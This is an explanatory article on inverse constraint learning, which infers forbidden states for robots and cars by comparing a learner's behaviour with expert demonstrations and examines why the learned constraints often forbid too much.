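# Learned constraints that encode the learner's own failures

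## How a machine infers what is forbidden by comparing itself with an expert

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what is forbidden from the behaviour of an expert, a person or machine that already follows the rules. Recordings of the expert at work are called demonstrations. A second system, the learner, trains on the same task without the rules. A classifier then compares the behaviour of the two, and anything the learner does that the expert avoids becomes a candidate constraint. Engineers want such methods because many rules are hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the distance between cars merging on a highway, which can be shorter in slow, dense traffic but must be longer at speed in bad weather.

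The comparison finds differences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, but a prohibition is only one possible cause of a difference. The expert may have had no use for something that was allowed, or the learner may still be bad at the task. When the classifier marks a difference of that kind as forbidden, the machine learns an artifact, a constraint that matches no real prohibition.

### A robot in a garden

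Suppose a small robot carries tools from a garden gate to a shed. The state is the robot's situation at a given moment, here its position and heading. An action is what it does next, such as rolling forward or turning left. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The reward is a number the designer assigns to the robot's behaviour to express the task. Here the robot loses one point per second until it reaches the shed, so faster trips score higher. A constraint forbids certain states or actions, whatever the reward. A flower bed lies between the gate and the shed, and driving over it is forbidden, but the designer forgot to give the robot this constraint.

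The owner knows to avoid the bed. On her own trips, which serve as the demonstrations, she walks round it and arrives several seconds later than she could have. If she is competent and wants to be quick, the delay is evidence that something is wrong with the straight line. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with two bridges and a lion. In the real world the lion sits on the lower bridge, but it is missing from the simulator in which the learner trains. The expert gives up some reward by taking the upper bridge, and a learner that detects this loss can avoid the lower bridge without knowing about the lion.

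The flower bed is the true constraint, the set of states or actions that are actually forbidden. The learned constraint is the set that the trained classifier marks as forbidden. The method's success depends on how well the two match.

Either a penalty or a constraint on touching flowers can send the robot round the bed, but the constraint should keep working when the task changes. Liu and colleagues show this with a small calculation; the numbers here are illustrative. The straight route earns 10, the detour earns 9, and the expert takes the detour. A penalty of 1.5 on the straight route explains that choice, because it reduces the route's reward to 8.5. If the errand changes so that the detour earns only 8, the robot with the penalty drives over the flowers, because 8.5 is more than 8, while the robot with the constraint still goes round.

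All this assumes that the observer knows what the expert was trying to achieve. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, note that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether somebody is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or doing both. They therefore take the reward as given and learn only the constraint, which is the usual choice in the field. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists a known reward among the restrictive assumptions of existing work, along with the assumption that all the demonstrations came from one type of expert. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns separate preferences for each group, plus one constraint shared by all of them.

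### The imitation loop and the constraint loop

ICL shares its central step with a method for plain imitation. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted a learner to copy an expert without any reward at all. Their method, GAIL for short, pits the learner's policy against a discriminator, a classifier whose job is to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. It runs like this:

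1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes there.
2. Adjust the discriminator, which outputs a number D between 0 and 1 for every state and action, so that D goes up on the learner's records and down on the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy a little, treating log D as a cost, so that it drifts towards behaviour the discriminator mistakes for the expert's.
4. Return to the first step.

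The learner has succeeded when the discriminator can do no better than guess. Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. On the more demanding simulated robots, the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations.

ICL adds the known reward and changes what the classifier is for:

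1. Start with a learned constraint that forbids nothing.
2. Train the learner to collect as much reward as it can while respecting the current learned constraint. This reinforcement-learning step is the inner solver.
3. Train a classifier to separate the states the learner visits from the states in the demonstrations, and let its output become the new learned constraint.
4. Return to the second step, until the learner behaves like the expert.

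In the garden, the robot's first policy runs straight across the flowers. The owner never goes there, so the classifier flags that strip. The second policy shifts half a metre to the left, still on the flowers, and the classifier flags the new strip as well. After some rounds, the quickest unflagged route goes around the bed, where the owner walks, and the process stops. Liu and colleagues explain the method with a similar sequence on a grid.

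The inner solver enforces the constraint by training the policy on the reward minus a penalty, which is λ times the constraint's value. It raises λ while the policy breaks the constraint by more than a set tolerance and lowers λ otherwise. Each round therefore requires a full course of reinforcement learning, which is the most computationally demanding part of ICL and also a source of failures.

The classifier step is nearly the same in GAIL and ICL. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint update in ICL as training a classifier to distinguish what the learner visits from what the expert visits as sharply as possible. This is harmless in GAIL, where the discriminator isn't used to infer rules, but in ICL the classifier's output is interpreted as a description of what is forbidden in the world.

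### What the game guarantees

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, gave this loop a precise form as a game between two players, one choosing the learner's policy and the other choosing the constraint. Write J(policy, f) for the average total of some quantity f that a policy collects over one run. J(learner, r) is then the learner's reward, and J(learner, c) is its bill under a candidate constraint c. Kim and colleagues ask for the policy with the highest reward such that, for every candidate c in some fixed class,

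J(learner, c) − J(expert, c) ≤ 0.

No candidate, that is, may make the learner look worse than the expert. With the price λ included, the problem becomes

max over c, max over λ > 0, min over learner: J(expert, r − λc) − J(learner, r − λc).

The policy player maximises reward minus a weighted penalty given by the constraint c. The constraint player chooses the c that penalises the learner most relative to the expert. It considers the learners from all earlier rounds together, and a regularising term keeps c from changing too sharply from one round to the next.

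Their Theorem 3.1 concerns what comes out after N rounds. Let c* be the true constraint and T the length of a run. At least one of the N constraints has the property that a policy trained under it, with the expert's own bill as the tolerance, satisfies

J(learner, c*) − J(expert, c*) ≤ ε̄T and J(learner, r) ≥ J(expert, r).

Here ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, meaning how much worse it did per round than the best single constraint chosen in hindsight. Standard algorithms drive this towards zero over many rounds. So the learner gets at least as much reward as the expert and, in the limit, is at least as safe under the true constraint, without ever being given that constraint.

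The reward guarantee holds because the expert always meets a tolerance equal to its own constraint value. The inner solver therefore searches a set of policies that includes the expert's, and the best policy in that set has at least as high a reward. The safety guarantee bounds the learners' average excess over the expert's constraint value. Under the constraints in force in each round, this excess is at most zero because the inner solver enforces the tolerance. By the definition of regret, the excess under the candidate constraint that maximizes it in hindsight is greater by at most ε̄T. The true constraint c* is also a candidate, so the average excess under c* is at most ε̄T, and at least one round must do as well as the average.

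This guarantee holds even if the expert is not optimal. It requires that the candidate class contain the true constraint and that the inner solver work correctly, and Kim and colleagues do not address the errors from having only finitely many demonstrations.

The theorem does not guarantee that the learned constraint equals c*. For example, the learned constraint could forbid every spot in the garden where the owner has never set foot. A robot trained under it stays on her tracks. It never touches the flowers, since she never does, and it arrives no later than she does. Both halves of the theorem hold, even though the constraint is absurd. Gaurav and colleagues prove a related theorem in which their loop converges to the expert's behaviour. Their intuition is that in the long run everything except the expert's behaviour becomes infeasible.

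Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. They call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems, because it would require the right value everywhere, including places the learner has no reason to go. That is reasonable for a robot that will only ever carry tools from the same gate to the same shed. But the reason for learning a constraint was to apply it to other tasks as well, and Theorem 3.1 is about the task in the demonstrations. A second theorem covers new tasks, on average, provided that the demonstrations include enough tasks from the same distribution. Their maze experiment shows how the result changes when the demonstrations include only one task.

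Their experiments show how much the two goals can differ. They gave a simulated four-legged robot a speed limit of 0.75 in one task and a boundary line with a slope of 0.5 in another, and restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of the robot's velocity or position. After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was within 0.006 of the true one, and the slope agreed to three decimal places. This recovery was excellent, but it was helped by telling the machine in advance which quantity to look at. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the loop no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but the resulting policy still got more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

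*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still describes these methods as having few theoretical guarantees about how accurately they recover the constraint.

### The score behind the flag

What does the classifier compute, if it does its job perfectly? Let L(s) be the learner's visit frequency in state s, the share of its time that it spends there, and let E(s) be the expert's. (Ho and Ermon's formal version, the occupancy measure, counts pairs of states and actions and gives later steps less weight. The argument is the same.) Show the classifier equal amounts of data from both sides, and let D(s) be the probability it assigns to "this came from the learner". Under cross-entropy, the usual objective for training classifiers, state s contributes

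L(s) · ln D(s) + E(s) · ln(1 − D(s)).

To find the best D(s), set the derivative to zero. This gives L(s)/D(s) = E(s)/(1 − D(s)), and so

D(s) = L(s) / (L(s) + E(s)).

Most classifiers first compute a raw score, the log-odds ln(D/(1 − D)), and then squash it into a probability. Put the best D(s) into the log-odds and the sum in the denominator cancels:

score(s) = ln( L(s) / E(s) ).

The best classifier scores a state by the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) contains the general lemma about the optimal classifier, and Qadri and colleagues state the formula for the first round of ICL. They train the classifier on pairs of states, one from the learner and one from the expert, and reward it for scoring the learner's state higher. This gives the same optimum up to a constant. Developers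 train reward models for chatbots on pairs in the same way.

Here, a high score always means that behaviour is flagged as more typical of the learner than of the expert. The literature is not consistent about this. Ho and Ermon's D is high for the learner, and Kim and colleagues label the learner's data +1 and the expert's −1. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, define D as the probability that the expert produced the behaviour, and note that GAIL does the reverse. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) describes GAIL itself with the expert's frequency in the numerator. These conventions carry the same information with opposite signs, so it is easy to misread a plot.

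Suppose the garden robot is partway through training and spends 70% of its time on the lawn, where the owner also walks. It spends 10% on the forbidden shortcut across the flower bed and 10% on a gravel side path, which is permitted and as quick as the lawn but which the owner, out of habit, rarely uses. It spends the last 10% in a ditch, because it steers badly and keeps falling in. The owner spends 0.1% of her time in each of the flower bed, the path and the ditch, because of an occasional careless step or stray tracker reading.

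| Place | Learner | Expert | Score | Really forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 70% | 99.7% | −0.35 | No |
| Shortcut over the flowers | 10% | 0.1% | 4.6 | Yes |
| Gravel side path | 10% | 0.1% | 4.6 | No |
| Ditch | 10% | 0.1% | 4.6 | No |

The shortcut, the side path and the ditch all score ln 100, about 4.6. Any threshold that flags one of them therefore flags all three, even though only one of those flags is correct.

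More demonstrations of the same trips won't help, since they only make the 0.1% estimate more precise. A different training objective won't help either, because any score that depends only on the two frequencies must be the same in all three places. In practice, Kim and colleagues fit a network to the labels +1 and −1 by least squares. The best fit is (L − E)/(L + E), which is 0.98 in all three places. The constraint player's payoff in their game depends on the difference L − E, which is 9.9 percentage points in all three. A real network also generalises from one place to its neighbours, so its outputs might differ a little, but nothing in its training raises the score for the flowers and lowers it for the gravel.

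Knowing how each detour affects travel time would break the tie. The shortcut saves seconds, the side path makes no difference and the ditch takes longer. The classifier never receives this information. ICL relies on the inner solver to produce only advantageous behaviour for comparison, and the robot in the ditch is an example of the solver failing to do so.

The score is infinite where the expert's frequency is exactly zero, and Qadri and colleagues use this in their theory to define a flagged state. But with real data, a zero may be only weak evidence that the expert avoids a place. In a sample of 200 independent moments from the owner's trips, a place where she spends 0.1% of her time would be missing about four times out of five. Ho and Ermon warned in 2016 that most of the expert's frequencies in a large environment will be zero in any finite sample, and that a learner forced to match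 them exactly would avoid those places "simply due to lack of data".

ICL keeps its old learners because the current learner may come to imitate the expert perfectly. L then equals E, and the score is zero wherever the two go. A new classifier trained at that point could not flag the flower bed, because neither of them drives over it. Kim and colleagues therefore compute the constraint against all previous learners, while Gaurav and colleagues use a weighted mixture of past policies, with more weight on those least like the expert. As a result, earlier learners' visits to both the flower bed and the ditch continue to affect the constraint.

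### From a difference to a prohibition

Getting from the score to a rule requires inferring that an action is forbidden if the learner takes it and the expert does not. Kim and colleagues say, slightly more cautiously, that actions a reward-maximising policy takes and the expert does not are *likely* to be forbidden. How likely depends on four premises.

1. The expert would have done it if it were allowed.
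2. The flagged state is itself forbidden, and is not merely a step towards something forbidden.
3. The learner does it because it pays, not because it errs.
4. The comparison data (the behaviour set against the demonstrations, usually the learner's own) and the features that the classifier reads carry no other mark of their source.

The premise about what the expert would have done fails for the gravel path, because the owner could have taken it but had no reason to. It also fails when an expert avoids a high-reward action for private reasons, such as disliking the walk past the compost, because the recorded reward then differs slightly from the one she was pursuing.

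Suppose a pond has a steep, wet bank, and only the water is forbidden. A robot that rolls onto the bank will slide into the water whatever it does next. The owner keeps her wheelbarrow off the bank for the same reason, so the classifier flags both the bank and the water. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, ICL recovers exactly the states from which failure is already unavoidable. That constraint is arguably what one would want for this robot, but it is too strict for a robot with better brakes.

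The ditch example violates the premise that the forbidden behaviour would have earned more reward, but the choice of comparison data can help protect that premise. Zhang and colleagues use the demonstrations to fit a model of how the system moves. With this model, rather than an exploring learner, they generate variations on the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward. An expert's passing up a nearby higher-reward option is much stronger evidence of a constraint than a learner's failure. In an older line of work that Liu and colleagues review, the algorithm likewise gives priority to forbidding high-reward routes that are missing from the demonstrations. Neither approach does much to account for an expert who avoids a behaviour for private reasons.

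Suppose the owner recorded her trips on sunny mornings and the robot practised in the evening. A classifier can then separate the two sets of recordings perfectly by shadow length, without learning anything about flowers. Shadow length is a nuisance feature, meaning a property that reveals where the data came from but has no bearing on the task or the constraint. The formula gives long shadows a high score because they are common in the learner's data and rare in the expert's.

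None of these failures shows up in the classifier's accuracy, because an artifact separates the learner from the expert as well as a real prohibition does, and sometimes better.

### Training against the score

In both loops, the score shapes behaviour as well as describing it, because the policy is trained to keep its score low. The classifier must therefore meet additional requirements.

In a state that neither the learner nor the expert visits, L and E are both zero, so the formula doesn't determine a score. The training objective has no term for that state, and the network's output there is extrapolation. A policy trained for high reward and low scores will tend to reach states where the extrapolated score is too low. For example, suppose neither the owner nor the robot has ever crossed a bed of seedlings behind the shed, and the classifier gives it a low score because it is green and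 flat like the lawn. The next policy may well go through it. While the ICL loop is running, that trip enters the comparison data and the classifier flags the seedlings in the next round. If somebody freezes the classifier and trains a new policy against it, such errors are no longer corrected.

The way the discriminator's score is converted into a reward also matters, sometimes more than what the score measures. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices in GAIL-like methods. One common conversion always gives a positive reward, so the policy gains by prolonging the episode, while another always gives a negative reward, so the policy gains by ending it quickly. In half of their ten tasks, good behaviour also made episodes longer, because an episode ended if the robot fell over or dropped what it was holding. The always-positive reward did much better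 in those tasks, but its advantage vanished when they corrected for episode length. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the reward's bias toward long episodes rather than from imitating the expert.

Anwar and colleagues tested most directly whether a discriminator can double as a constraint. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, with the region behind a certain line off limits, using either their own constraint-learning method or a variant of GAIL that receives the known reward and uses the discriminator as the constraint. Both methods matched the expert on the original task, and watching the robot there would not have revealed any difference between the two constraints. They then transferred each learned constraint to two other robots, a simple point-like one that had to move in a circle and a four-legged one with two disabled legs. With the constraint from their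 own method, the new robots performed at expert level. With the GAIL discriminator, they never broke the true constraint but earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraint at all, which suggests that the discriminator had forbidden far too much. Their own method may have avoided this because it includes a term that penalises every additional prohibition.

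## Permitted behaviour the expert never needed to show

The owner avoids the gravel path only out of habit, but her recorded trips would look much the same if the path were forbidden. If the robot mistakenly learns that gravel is banned, the mistake does no harm on trips to the shed, but it causes problems when the owner sends the robot to the greenhouse at the end of the path.

How far such mistakes spread depends partly on the learner. Developers often give the learner a small bonus for random behaviour so that it keeps trying new things. Kim and colleagues point out that such a learner has some chance of reaching every reachable state. The constraint player gains whenever it forbids a state that the learner visits more than the expert does. If the robot enters some corner of the garden once in ten thousand steps and the owner never does, forbidding that corner still raises the payoff slightly,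 and nothing in the payoff counts against it. The constraint with the highest payoff therefore forbids every state the expert never visits.

### Adding as few prohibitions as possible

The same thing can happen without any learner. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the prohibitions that would make the demonstrations most probable. They assumed an expert who usually picks good routes but not always the best one. If C is the set of prohibitions and R is a route's reward, such an expert takes each route that C allows with probability

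P(route) = e^R / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the allowed routes. Every new prohibition removes terms from that sum, so the demonstrated routes become more probable. As long as C spares the demonstrations themselves, adding to it never makes the fit worse. With no other restriction, the most likely constraint is again the one that forbids everything the expert didn't do.

Scobee and Sastry's remedy is to add one prohibition at a time and stop early. At each step their algorithm forbids the single state, action or feature that removes the most probability from undemonstrated routes. It stops when the next prohibition would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. (They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted routes differ from observed ones.)

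To see what this does and doesn't fix, suppose the garden's flower route has a reward of 1, the lawn and the gravel 0 each, and the ditch −3, and that every recorded trip goes over the lawn.

| Forbidden so far | Z(C) | Probability of the lawn | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.77 | 21% | |
| Flowers | 2.05 | 49% | 0.84 |
| Flowers, gravel | 1.05 | 95% | 0.67 |
| Flowers, gravel, ditch | 1.00 | 100% | 0.05 |

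With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their main examples, the algorithm forbids the flowers and the gravel and stops before forbidding the ditch. Stopping early keeps it from forbidding options that nobody would choose anyway, but not from forbidding an alternative that is as good as the demonstrated one. More recordings of the same errand wouldn't help. Under this model, somebody with no preference between lawn and gravel takes the gravel about half the time, so the probability of ten trips without it is roughly one in 800. That makes a ban on gravel a reasonable inference under the model, which doesn't account for people taking the same route out of habit.

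In a simulated test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered a forbidden state, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. False positives became rarer with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the inferred prohibitions were false even though the predicted behaviour closely matched the demonstrations.

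In another experiment, 16 volunteers were recorded walking round an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its squares, and it also forbade three squares of open floor. A lower threshold would have included the missed squares but risked forbidding more open floor.

This problem persists in recent work. The algorithm in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* adds prohibitions in much the same way, choosing only among squares that no expert visited. Its demonstrations came from two kinds of expert, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, whose different routes should cover more of the grid. Over 50 repetitions, it found about 95% of the forbidden squares, but on average 13% of the squares it flagged were permitted. False positives were most common with a single demonstration,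 and they rose slightly when the grid grew while the number of demonstrations stayed at 20.

### Routes that would have paid more

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, avoid the gravel mistake by requiring stronger evidence. They start from an optimal demonstration and search for trajectories that score better on the same objective while satisfying every known rule, including the physics, the control limits, and the start and goal. An optimal expert would have taken a better trajectory if it were allowed, so each one must break the unknown constraint somewhere. Neither the gravel nor the ditch saves time, so the method finds no evidence that either is banned.

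A trajectory that scores better than the expert's doesn't show which of its states is forbidden. The method therefore divides the space into cells and looks for a way to label each one safe or unsafe so that every demonstration stays in safe cells and every better-scoring trajectory crosses at least one unsafe cell. To find the cells that are certainly unsafe, it marks one cell at a time as safe and checks whether any labelling of the others still meets these conditions. If none does, the cell must be unsafe.

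Their smallest example is a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, ways to mark cells as allowed or forbidden. Four demonstrations leave 256 possibilities, because eight cells remain unvisited. The lower-cost trajectories reduce these to three, which differ only in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. No task in that grid could resolve the ambiguity, because no lower-cost route passes through only one of the two.

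Chou and colleagues prove that certainty is possible only for an outer layer of the forbidden region, as thick as the distance the system can travel in one time step. A trajectory that goes deeper also crosses that layer, which could be the only part that makes it unsafe. Their method also depends on the expert being nearly optimal. In an experiment with human drivers in a simulator, they treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human trajectory's cost. Above 90%, the probability they assigned to its being unsafe fell, reaching zero when the costs were equal. This experiment had the largest errors of all the experiments.

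Searching all better-scoring trajectories is also impractical for complicated robots. Kim and colleagues tested a modified version on their four-legged robot, replacing the search over trajectories with a reinforcement-learning search for higher-reward behaviour. Its estimate of the speed limit was off by 0.246, while their own method was off by 0.249 after one round and 0.006 after ten. On that task, their method's advantage seems to come from repeating the comparison, which the modified version did only once. On the position task, their method was already more accurate after one round.

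Zhang and colleagues have since made the idea work without a known model of the physics. They prove that if the expert is globally optimal, any variation on its behaviour that gets more reward, counting the best permitted continuation, must break the constraint at some step. In four simulated mazes, they measured each learned constraint's overlap with the true one, which is the area that both forbid divided by the area that at least one forbids. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 and 0.379 for two competitors. But for every method, they counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden. The overlaps therefore show which method best located the forbidden areas, but not whether any method would forbid too much without that fixed threshold.

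### Ten goals in one maze

Another remedy is to observe the expert on other tasks. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 10-by-10 maze with 36 wall cells and 64 open cells. The learner could walk through walls, but every step inside one violated the true constraint. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal cell in the rightmost column and two possible starting points on the left.

They trained one constraint on a single task and, for comparison, a separate constraint on each of the ten. They then combined those ten by averaging their outputs and, separately, by taking the highest output in each cell. Finally, they trained one constraint on the data from all ten tasks together. Their paper shows the results as grids of zeros and ones, and the following table counts the cells.

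| Learned constraint | Cells flagged | Open cells flagged | Overlap | Goal cells flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 51 | 15 | 36/51 = 0.71 | 7 of 10 |
| Average of ten | 52 | 16 | 36/52 = 0.69 | 6 of 10 |
| Maximum of ten | 69 | 33 | 36/69 = 0.52 | 10 of 10 |
| Trained on all ten | 36 | 0 | 36/36 = 1.00 | 0 of 10 |

All four constraints flag every real wall, so their only errors are forbidding too much. The single-task constraint has an overlap of 0.71, yet it puts seven of the ten goals inside imaginary walls. The maximum is useless for every task because it forbids all ten goals. It also blocks the only passage from the left side of the maze to the right.

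The garden example shows why combining finished constraints fails. On trips to the shed, the robot spends 10% of its time on the gravel and the owner 0.1%, so the gravel's score is ln(10/0.1), or 4.6. Suppose that on trips to the greenhouse the robot spends 40% of its time on the gravel and the owner 60%. The score is then ln(40/60), or −0.4, so a constraint trained only on those trips would leave the path open. The average of the two scores is 2.1 and the maximum is 4.6. Both are well above zero, where a state becomes more typical of the learner than of the expert, so both combinations still forbid the path.

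Pooling the data means adding up the visits across both errands before computing the score. The robot's total is then 50 and the owner's 60.1, which gives a score of −0.2, so the path is open. The owner's heavy use of the gravel on one errand outweighs the robot's use of it on the other. If neither of them goes near the flower bed on the way to the greenhouse, the flower bed's score stays at 4.6. As a further safeguard, Kim and colleagues exclude in advance any candidate constraint that the expert would break on any of the recorded tasks.

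A separately trained network's outputs are also guesses for corridors that neither its learner nor its expert entered. Taking the maximum keeps every guess that wrongly flags a cell. Kim and colleagues did not try forbidding only the cells that all ten networks flag. Doing so would remove many imaginary walls, but it would also remove a real wall if even one network did not flag it because the learner in that network's training task never crossed it.

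The learner probably didn't cause the 15 false walls. A planner computed the routes through the maze, so the learner wasn't navigating badly, and the same kind of learner produced no false walls once the demonstrations covered all ten goals. The false positives of Scobee and Sastry are even clearer evidence, since their method calculates the expected behaviour from a model and trains no learner. Thin demonstrations are therefore enough to cause over-caution, though a poor learner can cause it separately. Changing only the demonstrations or only the learner can show which is responsible. A false prohibition came from thin demonstrations if adding new errands removes it, and from the learner if better training removes it while the demonstrations stay the same.

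### How many errands are enough

Liu and colleagues call constraint inference ill-posed because several constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Kim and colleagues give a condition, their Lemma 3.2, under which only one remains. They represent a constraint as a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. An expert who would earn more reward by breaking the constraint goes right up to its limit, which gives one equation in those numbers. Recovering all the numbers requires as many optimal experts as there are pairs, each with a different task, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'.

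The lemma would require 400 such experts for the maze, treated as a grid with four possible moves per cell. It also requires each expert to take every possible action at least occasionally, which excludes anyone who obeys an absolute ban like the one on the flower bed. Real demonstrations rarely come close to meeting these conditions.

Ten tasks were enough in the maze because the experiment required much less. The grid records only whether each cell's output is above or below a threshold, and a network can fill in an unvisited cell from its neighbours. The ten goals also led the expert into the parts of the maze that the single-task constraint had forbidden. If all ten had been in the top-right corner, the corridor down the right-hand side might well have stayed forbidden.

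Kim and colleagues' theorem about average performance on new tasks is far less demanding, because the number of recorded tasks it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. The multi-task method is still in use. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies it to train functions that keep a controller inside a safe region.

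Choosing the errands deliberately should reduce the number needed. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) criticises existing methods for using whatever demonstrations they are given, even when these reveal little about the constraint. Its algorithm instead generates demonstrations to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the garden, that would mean asking the owner to fetch something from the greenhouse.

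### Allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that guarantees safety but is over-cautious as a result. It works without data from the learner or knowledge of the experts' goals. For each expert, it adds up features such as speed or closeness to other cars over a run, then averages these totals across runs. It permits any policy whose average totals are a weighted average of the experts'.

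Suppose the unknown rule allows at most five minutes a day on the lawn, and one expert averages two minutes while another averages four. Any mixture of their behaviour averages between two and four minutes, so it also obeys the rule. The guarantee holds for any number of limits, even if the experts aren't optimal, provided that every expert is safe and each limit applies to a weighted sum of the features.

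Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set would be safe in every case. For any policy outside the mixtures, some combination of rewards and constraints makes all the experts optimal and that policy unsafe. If nobody knows what the owner wanted, her avoidance of the gravel is compatible with a ban, and a method that guarantees safety has to allow for one. Methods that permit more behaviour need stronger assumptions, usually that the reward is known.

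Kim and colleagues object that this makes the learner "simply replay previous expert behavior" and may leave it doing very badly on a new task. The experiments partly support this objection. In 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells, CoCoRL performed exactly as well as picking the best of the demonstrated policies for each new goal. It did better when the physics changed, because the copied policies became unsafe while CoCoRL found new ones that respected the limits. In a driving simulator, it learned from cars turning left and right at an intersection and then drove safely straight on, which none of the demonstrations had shown. How far the method generalises therefore depends heavily on the features. A mixture of speeds and distances leaves room for new manoeuvres, but if the features are simply visits to each place, the learner treats any place that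 no expert visited as off limits.

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) likewise defines the safe region in terms of features, but it describes CoCoRL's use of averages over whole demonstrations as unsuitable for its own test environments. CoCoRL can also need a lot of data, and in the driving simulator it took about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the permitted set was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car then used a default controller that stops before the intersection and stays there.

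## States from which failure can no longer be avoided

Control engineers distinguish the failure set from the backward reachable tube. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, such as being in the garden's pond. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which failure can no longer be avoided, so it includes both the pond and its slippery bank. More exactly, a state lies outside the tube if some policy can keep the system out of the failure set forever from that state, even under the worst possible disturbance, such as wind or a slippery surface.

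### Two cars and one tree

The size of the tube depends on the physical system that has to avoid the failure. Suppose a car drives towards a tree along a lane too narrow to swerve in. At speed v and with braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop.

| Speed | Stopping distance, braking at 5 m/s² | Stopping distance, braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
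| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |

Both cars have the same failure set, which is hitting the tree. But at 10 m/s and 15 metres from the tree, the car with good brakes can still stop and the other can't. An expert driving the car with worse brakes never gets into that situation, while an expert driving the other car sometimes does, so ICL can learn a different constraint for each car.

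### Why demonstrations cannot separate the two sets

Qadri and colleagues begin with two versions of the expert's problem. In one, the expert maximises some measure of performance while staying out of the failure set. In the other, the expert maximises the same measure while staying out of the whole tube. Their Lemma 4.1 shows that the two problems have the same solutions:

1. A policy that never fails can't enter the tube, because failure would follow.
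2. A policy that never enters the tube never fails, because the failure set is part of the tube.

The two rules therefore permit the same policies and share the same best policy, so no number of demonstrations can show which rule the expert had in mind.

The argument is exact when a state in the tube does lead to failure. With random wind, a car might enter the tube on a calm day and not crash, so the lemma requires an expert who plans for the worst wind. It also requires trips that last long enough for the failure to occur. If the recording stops at a finish line five metres before the tree, an expert can cross the line at 10 m/s without a recorded crash.

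Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) had already used the underlying fact in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*. They generated demonstrations for a simulated pendulum with a controller that intervened only when the pendulum was about to enter the tube, and noted that this removed only trajectories that were already infeasible. They used the controller as a convenient way to produce safe demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues later turned the underlying fact into a result about what ICL learns.

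### What one perfect round returns

Theorem 4.2 concerns a single round of ICL with a perfect inner solver and a perfect classifier. Both the expert and the learner maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. The proof runs as follows:

1. The first learned constraint forbids nothing, so the learner is free to go anywhere. Because of the bonus, it has some chance of visiting every state.
2. The expert never enters the tube, by the lemma. Because of the same bonus, it has some chance of visiting every state outside the tube.
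3. The best classifier's score is therefore infinite inside the tube, where the expert's visit frequency is zero, and finite everywhere else.
4. If an infinite score means "forbidden", the learned constraint is exactly the tube.

The second step matters a great deal, because an expert with no preference for randomness leaves many safe states unvisited, such as the gravel path. The learned constraint then includes those states as well as the tube. Demonstrations of many different tasks can replace randomness, but only if together they take the expert to every safe state. This idealised procedure therefore forbids at least the tube, and with ordinary demonstrations it will forbid more.

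### The agile car and the sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. The car had to drive between given start and goal positions without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1. By default, it moved forward at 0.6 units per second. An agile version could change that speed by up to 1.5 and a sluggish version by up to 0.7, and the same numbers limited how fast each could turn. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

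The two tubes differ because the agile car can resist the disturbance better. When facing the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance's strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance can push it into the obstacle before it has turned away.

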